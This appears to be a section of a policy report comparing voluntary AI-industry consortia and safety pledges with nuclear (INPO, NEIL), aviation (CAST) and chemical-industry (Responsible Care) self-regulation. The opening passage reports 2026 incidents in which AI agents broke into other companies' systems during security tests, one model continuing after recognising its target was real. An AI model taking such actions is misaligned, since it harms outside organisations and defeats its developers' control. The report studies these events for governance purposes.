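Google's case was different because Google knew about the incident. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July and felt that it did not have to tell the public. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) observes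 that Google was by then one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

| Company | What happened | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July |
| OpenAI | Agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May | Reports in September |
| Anthropic | Four cases of unauthorised access, the earliest in January | Anthropic's posts on 30 July and 9 September |
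| Meta | A model hacked another company's systems during testing | Meta's confirmation in early August |
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May | Press reports on 18 September |

*OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) reports the RubyGems attack, and Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026) reports Meta's confirmation.

The incidents were similar, but they had different causes. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake, and the models got out through it. Anthropic therefore regards its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, although one older model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

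The later cases were also not independent of each other. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular was running the tests for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and that it attributed the breaches all four disclosed from those tests to the same issue. A faulty test set-up at one supplier is less alarming as evidence about the models than four developers separately losing control of theirs would be, and is more a lesson in how to manage suppliers.

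For information sharing, the most important fact is that all four of Anthropic's cases occurred in tests built by the same partner. The first was in January. If Anthropic had noticed it then and warned the others, they could have checked their own tests with that partner months before the breaches in May. An exchange of incidents should prevent this kind of loss. The FMF's agreement had been in place for almost a year, but nobody sent a warning because nobody knew one was needed.

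Once the search began, information moved quickly by other routes. OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the relevant developers by the end of the month. Irregular, a supplier to all four companies, thus did part of a broker's job. The published accounts do not mention the FMF's channel, but it is confidential, so members could have used it without outsiders knowing.

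It is hard to judge how much remains undiscovered. In late September, Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most may turn out to be trivial, and the total depends on what counts as an incident, but the backlog is very large for companies that had publicly described only a handful.

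### Do companies share only what pays?

The public record fits the model's prediction fairly well: the cheaper a finding is to disclose, the better the evidence that rivals share it.

| Kind of information | Likely cost to the sender | Public evidence that rivals share it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to copy models | Low | Three companies reportedly share it through the FMF |
| Jailbreaks | Low to moderate | The FMF confirms exchanges but gives no totals |
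| Test results on released models | Moderate | One published exchange, in 2025 |
| Failures to contain a model | High | Public statements and warnings from a shared supplier |
| Dangerous abilities of unreleased models | High | No published example |

This pattern could also arise because companies have the most reason to keep their most sensitive exchanges secret. The bottom rows of the table would then show little even if companies shared generously. For instance, Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks, but that doesn't prove it kept anything from its rivals, who had heard about the problem from Irregular at about the same time.

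What companies share is also worth taking seriously when their motive is commercial. When Anthropic fixes a jailbreak that OpenAI discovered, it protects its reputation and makes it harder for a criminal to get help with a weapon. Safety work that also helps a business is likely to survive a change of management or a bad quarter. But the public also needs companies to share some findings that would cause the sender a greater loss than it can hope to recover. In the model, no amount of monitoring will get companies to share these findings unless someone reduces that loss or penalizes companies for withholding them.

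Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence that companies sometimes go further. Anthropic published incidents that two of the victims had not noticed, and it could have kept quiet for longer. A wish to sell more software seems a poor explanation, because the disclosure required Anthropic to tell three organisations that it had broken into their systems. Sceptics can still find a commercial motive. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Anthropic likewise pointed out in its post that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

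Timing probably mattered more. OpenAI had already taken the worst of the publicity, and a company that follows with a smaller admission looks responsible by comparison. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) described other AI companies as having "jumped on the bandwagon" with incidents of their own. The first disclosure lowered c for everyone else. Getting a company to go first is difficult, and OpenAI did so only after its agents had broken into another company, which could have disclosed the incident itself.

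A consortium could make use of this effect without waiting for another victim. Its members could agree that whenever one reports a serious incident, the others will search their own records for the same fault and report the result within a fixed time, even if they find nothing. In July, Anthropic urged other developers to carry out such reviews, and its own first search took about a day. If members had to look, they could no longer benefit from not knowing, and the broker could easily spot any member that failed to answer.

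## Nuclear power and aviation: peer exchange with outside backing

American nuclear operators already work under a rule of this kind. After a serious accident or near miss at one plant, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can send every other operator recommendations they must act on, and its inspectors later check at each plant whether they have. The industry set up INPO in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Supporters of AI consortia often cite it alongside the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which airlines, manufacturers and unions work with their regulator. Companies in both industries share a great deal of information, but under federal agencies that can close a plant or ground an aircraft.

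### Why nuclear operators police each other

The Three Mile Island accident began when a relief valve stuck open. The presidential commission that investigated it noted eleven earlier failures of this kind, but the industry as a whole had not learned from any of them. Officials later recalled that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident.

Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the Three Mile Island accident injured nobody but showed utilities that one badly run reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them. A company that wanted to keep its own reactors running therefore had to care how the others ran theirs. Rees based the book on well over a hundred interviews, and in his account INPO became a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling.

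Shared fate gives a company a good reason to watch its neighbours, but it does not stop free riding, so INPO also sets requirements for its members. INPO describes them in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Members must report operating events to INPO, the most urgent within six business days and the rest within 30 or 90 days. INPO analyses the events and issues four levels of report. The top two levels contain recommendations that members must follow.

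INPO's members also promise not to use what they learn for competitive advantage, much as members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) do. But the FMF has published no equivalent of INPO's duty to report or its inspections to check whether members acted on warnings.

### A plant evaluation from start to finish

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described one of its inspections. An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers who join for that inspection only and cannot come from the utility under review.

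The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watches maintenance and operations and tests control-room crews on simulated emergencies. It does not use a checklist, because INPO thinks checklists encourage box-ticking. Writing and reviewing the report takes up to two more weeks. INPO has since begun alternating full peer reviews with smaller visits whose size depends on how well the plant is doing, but inspectors still come about every two years. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored each plant's data between visits.

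At the end, the team leaders meet the utility's chief executive. They present the findings and often add impressions they cannot yet support with data, hoping to catch a decline early. INPO gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

Once a year, INPO's president meets the utilities' chief executives in private and reads out the grade of every site. When the National Commission described this meeting, 26 utilities took part. About 40% of sites received a 1, the best grade, 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. At the conference dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

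Attendance is compulsory, and this seems to affect what chief executives pay attention to. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, as saying that he always knew what was going on at his company's two Michigan reactors but knew less about two of its coal units in Ohio.

A bad grade also raises a utility's insurance costs. Utilities insure against damage, decontamination and lost power at their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL sees INPO's evaluations and charges better-rated sites less. It also requires each operator to belong to INPO or prove that it has equivalent oversight. No operator had tried the second option by the time the National Commission reported.

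The NRC separately inspects plants for compliance with federal rules, while INPO applies standards that often go further. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it makes sure the NRC learns of any violation it finds that the utility has not reported. The FMF worries about sharing forums that trigger a duty to report. Nuclear operators have worked under such a duty and still share information, but they cannot easily leave INPO, and outsiders cannot measure what they withhold.

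INPO also has an answer to Karpf's worry that companies will hire away the people who inspect them. It matches the industry's salaries and borrows staff from its members. This is expensive. INPO has around 375 permanent and loaned employees for 22 member companies, and its budget of about $110 million comes mostly from members' dues.

### Peach Bottom

The case that made INPO's reputation was the shutdown of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Austin (1988), the company's president, sent the NRC a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history for the company's board. Together with the NRC's own records, it gives the following sequence:

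| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant a 5, the lowest grade |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the company's two top executives in private |
| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company $200,000 over operators' errors |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
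| September 1987 | INPO lowers the grade to 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board |
| February 1988 | Austin resigns |
| April 1989 | The NRC allows a restart |

The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown order. Pate's letter supports a different account, in which engineers working with the operators alerted the NRC. In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to make its control-room crews more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep on shift and told the company's managers, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC. An internal investigation later collected allegations that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

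INPO correctly diagnosed the company's management problems more than two years before the shutdown, but its warnings did not fix them. The National Commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom kept running for 15 months after receiving one. INPO had raised the grade five months before the NRC closed the plant, and Pate admitted that conditions had been worse than the company had told INPO. Peers on scheduled visits can judge a plant's standards but may not see what happens during the night.

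INPO had more effect after the shutdown. A panel of executives from other utilities told the company that its recovery plan blamed the operators for failures that began at headquarters. The company's managers resisted. At one meeting, by Pate's account, the chief executive asked why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. Pate then wrote directly to the board, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

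Austin forwarded it on 29 January, saying he thought it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the shutdown's cost to the company at about $250 million.

Peer pressure thus helped to remove executives who had not responded to two years of private warnings. But by then the plant was closed and losing money, and Zech, the NRC's chairman, had final authority over when it could reopen. INPO still takes the same steps with members that do not respond. It goes to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally suspends the member. The first two steps would be easy to copy for a frontier developer. Suspension would matter much less unless an insurer, a customer or a government treated it as a reason to act.

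### Davis-Besse

In February 2002, during a refuelling shutdown at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, workers found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. The steel there should have been about six inches thick. In places, only a stainless-steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water.

The owner, FirstEnergy, had not acted on several signs of corrosion, probably because it put production first. INPO and the NRC also missed the danger. An NRC task force later found that reactors abroad had already had trouble with similar parts, but few people in the American industry or at the NRC knew about it. Some who did know had wrongly decided that it did not apply to American plants. Prosecutors eventually charged two former employees and a contractor with hiding evidence from the regulator.

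This is a more serious failure for INPO than Peach Bottom, because spreading such lessons is its main job. It had been doing so for over 20 years, backed by inspectors, grades, an insurer and a regulator. In 2003 INPO began sending specialist teams to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the industry, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

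Davis-Besse also shows that visits and reports depend on what a company knows and is willing to show. The same limit applies to AI, where a developer could hide a warning sign more easily than a utility could hide a hole in a reactor, because an outsider would have to find the sign among millions of test records.

### What the nuclear record proves

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. The National Commission reported that automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen significantly since the 1980s and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen by a factor of six. By the end of 2024, the typical plant was available to produce more than 93% of its possible output. But unplanned shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows, and INPO is finding it hard to reach its current goal of halving the number of serious equipment and operating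 failures from the 2021 level.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company licensed to run an American reactor has always belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Government rules and enforcement also became stricter after 1979, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. And a utility loses revenue whenever a reactor stops unexpectedly, so it has a reason to prevent these shutdowns even if nobody grades it.

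Even INPO's targeted campaigns, which look like better evidence, don't clearly show that its work improves performance. Generator faults caused about five unplanned shutdowns a year by 2003, up from an average of two. INPO started specialist visits in 2004 and stopped them once performance improved, but because it acted after an unusually bad spell, the figures might have fallen anyway. A stronger test would compare plants that narrowly received a 3 with plants that narrowly received a 2 to see which improved faster, but INPO's confidentiality prevents outsiders from doing this.

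Electric utilities also offer a rough comparison from outside nuclear power. They opposed federal and state regulation of the toxic ash from coal plants and relied on a voluntary industry plan to manage it. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. One accident doesn't prove it, but this suggests that nuclear operators were careful for reasons beyond the habits of electric companies. The National Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it.

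### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team picks its targets

CAST began work in 1997. It focuses on types of accident rather than grading individual airlines, and its members include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) first ranks accident types by the risk they pose to passengers. It measures this risk in full planeloads, so an accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. The 65 accidents in its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) add up to 13.9 full planeloads. Failures of aircraft systems other than the engines rank first, followed by loss of control in flight and crashes in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

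Ranking accidents by risk gives different priorities from counting them. A team that only counted accidents would work on rough landings because they are more frequent, but twenty rough landings that each kill 1% of the people on board add up to 0.2, while one flight into a mountainside can count as 1.

CAST then looks for the causes behind the worst categories and picks the measures expected to reduce risk the most. Members voluntarily commit to carrying them out, and CAST evaluates the results and adds new measures. In some cases the FAA can make a measure compulsory, so an airline that declines it may have to adopt it later anyway.

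CAST's original goal was to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80% by 2007. Its supporters say it did better. *Regulation or Inspiration*, an article in Flying magazine, repeats a claim that CAST's measures reduced the fatality rate by 83%. NHTSA (2016), the US government's road safety agency, gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008 but credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

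Flying was also getting safer worldwide. According to ScienceBlog's *Airline safety continues to improve, new MIT study shows*, Arnold Barnett of MIT found that the global risk of dying on a passenger flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This amounts to halving the risk every decade, and the trend began about 30 years before CAST did. If American risk had merely followed that trend, half of it would have remained after ten years. The 83% fall left 17%, about a third as much.

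On these figures, CAST could claim credit for that gap at most, and other causes probably explain some of it. The two sources measure risk differently, and fatal crashes are so rare that one or two bad years at the start of the period would exaggerate the fall. Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents* (2026) credits technology and a positive safety culture for the long improvement, but Airbus has an interest in crediting technology because it sells new aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, gives much of the credit to pilots and airlines in *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety*. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports a 95% fall in deaths per 100 million passengers over 20 years and lists CAST as one of several programmes behind it.

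The method is still worth copying, however much credit CAST deserves. To use it, AI companies would have to agree on a unit of harm and on which events to count, and they have done neither. They would also need a shared record of what went wrong. Airlines have one because government investigators examine crashes, and because pilots and other staff report smaller errors in confidence, with NASA running the best-known scheme. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed a similar confidential database for people who work on AI. Such reports would show where problems occur, but someone would still have to rank them and choose which to fix, as CAST does.

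### Insurance as the enforcer

NEIL's role in the nuclear system has led some writers to ask whether an insurer could discipline AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers the most developed argument. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the answer, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

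His argument starts from the fact that a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer could pay at most $10 billion in damages, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of its model causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $30 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger, even though this would be well worth it to everyone else.

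Suppose the law makes the developer insure the full $100 billion. Ignoring overheads, a fair premium is $100 million a year. If the insurer waives the premium for developers that take the precaution, the developer saves $100 million by spending $30 million. But if the insurer charges everyone the same, the developer saves nothing by being careful, not even the $10 million that was at stake before. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage.

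Trout thinks insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard. The insurer can charge more for higher risks, leave the customer to pay part of each loss, inspect, set safety conditions, refuse cover and pay for safety research. He acknowledges that insurers often do this badly. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, and others have encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information.

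He expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. Users can leave a chatbot that gives bad answers, but the organisations that AI agents broke into during tests in 2026 had no such option. He also mentions the danger of an "AI Three Mile Island", which no single company has enough reason to prevent.

Trout's solution resembles NEIL. He proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic owned it together, they would share the cost of each other's accidents and so have a financial reason to inspect one another. He doubts such an insurer would form on its own, so he wants the government to make this cover compulsory. He would also forbid a developer to meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, since it would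 be insuring itself.

The nuclear precedent is weaker here than it looks. NEIL covers a utility's own losses, and a damaged reactor is a very large loss. An AI model that attacks somebody else's servers leaves its developer's data centres intact. An AI insurer would therefore have to cover claims by victims, whose size would depend on court decisions. Trout favours liability without proof of fault, or liability that falls on one party alone, which would make the cost of claims easier to predict. Ball's plan would instead leave an insurer with less to cover, because it would shield certified developers from some lawsuits.

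Pricing the risk is also difficult. NEIL can draw on decades of data from similar reactors, whereas nobody knows whether the chance of a $100 billion AI accident is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. The insurer would also need enough capital to pay such a claim. But even before it could price the risk accurately, it could be useful by refusing to cover developers that would not admit inspectors.

### How far the precedents fit AI

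Simpson and colleagues studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in governing frontier AI because they draw on companies' expertise and resources. They take four lessons from each industry and make recommendations to national regulators as well as consortia. Because they chose two industries in which consortia had helped, their study can show how a consortium succeeds but not how often consortia do.

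Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some important ways. A few companies dominate it, an accident at one harms the others, and the government struggles to match their knowledge. Private meetings like INPO's would be easier to hold with the FMF's six chief executives than they were with 26.

Peer visits are the hardest part for AI companies to copy. Most utilities did not compete for customers when INPO began, so an engineer from Ohio who learned how a Pennsylvania plant maintained its pumps could not use the knowledge to take business from it. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth a great deal of money. Michael Bromwich, then the federal regulator of offshore drilling, raised a similar objection with the National Commission, warning that oil companies might not want rivals to see their proprietary technology. AI companies could use independent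 evaluators instead, as Anthropic has begun to do. This would protect their secrets better, but they would lose inspectors who know good practice from their own daily work and take ideas back to their own companies.

Reactors also change slowly enough for INPO to inspect each plant every two years. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time, so INPO's continuous monitoring is a closer match for AI than its inspections.

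The biggest difference is the regulator. An American utility needs a licence, and it knows which agency can suspend its operations and what rules it must meet to resume them. The US government can also force a frontier model off the market, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Companies may fear such a power when it has no published standards, but they have little reason to accept a poor grade from their peers and fix the problem, because they cannot tell whether doing so would protect them.

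## Chemicals and AI pledges: voluntary programmes without penalties

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on peer pressure, without backing from a regulator or insurer. It is the best-measured test of self-regulation without penalties, because federal law requires chemical plants to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners take part. Researchers could therefore compare members with non-members, which they cannot do in nuclear power because every operator belongs to INPO.

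### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with the Responsible Care programme, which its members ratified in October 1989. All of the association's roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, had to take part.

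According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, in areas such as emergency planning, pollution prevention and worker safety. The codes specified actions rather than results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

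Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of the study the association had never expelled one.

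In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, asked 192 member plants nine questions by telephone about policies the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about one in ten of all the plants called, answered every question. In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review, but the reviewers looked at companies' procedures and did not identify breaches of the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only 25% of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

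### Members and non-members compared

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than companies that had made no promise. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database that began in 1987. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, but they were large, and members owned about a third of the plants.

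King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, dividing the pounds released of each by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 1,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1,000/5,000, or 10.2. They then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally release that year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

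Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, perhaps by drawing the public's attention to them. Clean companies did not leave to avoid association with dirty ones, so the initial adverse selection does not seem to have grown worse.

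When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that membership slowed it.

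Companies also choose whether to join, which can distort any comparison between members and non-members. A programme that helps its members will still look useless if they are the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution, and one that does nothing will look effective if its members were going to cut pollution anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem with instrumental variables, which here are factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose pressure from local regulators makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow little extra, so it is more likely to join, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana,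 so if plants like the Louisiana one improve more than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause. To include companies with only one plant, the researchers used other factors, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

They found that, across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of reductions. Members' plants could still have been getting cleaner, but more slowly.

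The method assumes that a company does not apply what it learns at one plant to the others. If Dow used its New Jersey experience to clean up in Louisiana, the comparison would be unreliable. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger put the increase in air pollution per employee at 7–9% and found it in only some versions of the analysis. But neither the draft nor the published study found that membership reduced pollution on average.

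Membership may have reduced the consequences companies faced for polluting. King and Lenox point out that after an accident, a company can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. This gives some support to critics who fear that a private AI body would weaken public oversight.

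### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

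The instrumental variable was the share of a company's toxic releases that came under strict federal air-pollution rules. A company that had to cut these releases anyway could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, but equipment that cleans exhaust gases does not prevent falls or tank explosions.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. In the model presented in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. The model's figure for accidents that involved process failures or breaches related to the codes is 6.70, which cannot be right because those accidents are a subset of the total.

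A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Matching cannot account for differences that the data do not record, but this estimate is easier to believe, and a reduction of that size would still save about $180 million a year.

Responsible Care could have reduced accidents without reducing pollution, because the two affect a company's profits differently. An explosion destroys equipment and can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often reduce the risk cheaply by paying more attention to it, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Responsible Care encouraged this attention by making chief executives sign annual safety reports and face their peers at quarterly regional meetings. Cutting toxic releases usually requires expensive equipment, and a company that bought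 it might get little in return because the law left several of the chemicals unregulated.

If AI follows the same pattern, a voluntary body will help developers most with precautions that are already in their own interest, such as fixing a jailbreak before it causes bad publicity. It will do much less to persuade a company to delay a profitable model to protect people who are not its customers.

### What outside certification changed

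In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. By then, laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988, and companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Certification started in 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

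By 2002, the industry was answering King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King later cited a federal report according to which his research with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care to "achieve its promise" (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

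Later evaluations do not show that third-party certification reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions before and after certification with those of other plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. The 2014 draft of the accident study also suggests that membership no longer reduced accidents significantly after 1995, perhaps because non-members had caught up.

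The disappointing results are probably due in large part to what the auditors were asked to check. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The association brought in outsiders, but asked them to check whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not whether its emissions were low, so a plant could pass even if its well-documented plan committed it to very little.

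The auditors that SAFA plans to qualify and the external audits in September's White House accord could have the same weakness. Confirming that a developer has a risk committee and a testing procedure does not establish that its models are safe to release.

### AI companies' pledges and their scores

AI companies have made promises much like those of Responsible Care. In July 2023 seven companies, including all six current members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), made eight commitments to the Biden White House on safety testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

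*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from the commitments, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

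The results on sharing information and protecting models varied widely from item to item:

| Item | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

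Every company received credit for joining a forum because all belonged to the US government's AI consortium. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members used the consortium to share information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the item on government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, though some of the eleven mostly don't develop their own models.

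FMF members scored 74.4% on average and the other companies 40.7%. This gap does not by itself show that the consortium works, because the comparison has the same flaw as a simple comparison of chemical plants. The FMF's members are among the largest developers and might have scored well without it. Companies also received most of the points for sharing information on risks for being members, so the gap partly reflects membership itself rather than its effects.

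At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

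Many of the frameworks left important decisions open. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause in development, or would act "as appropriate", often without saying who would decide. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which could let the whole industry relax its standards. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but this gives developers a reason to keep the wording vague.

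These scores are out of date, because companies have since rewritten their policies and released far more capable models. For the most recent broad assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of experts graded nine companies, and none scored above C+ overall. Grades ranged from B- to F on safety frameworks and from B+ to D- on information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic at 2.66 points, OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, with failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

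A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given the top three scores of 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. The small rises may mean little, because the index had changed some of its indicators.

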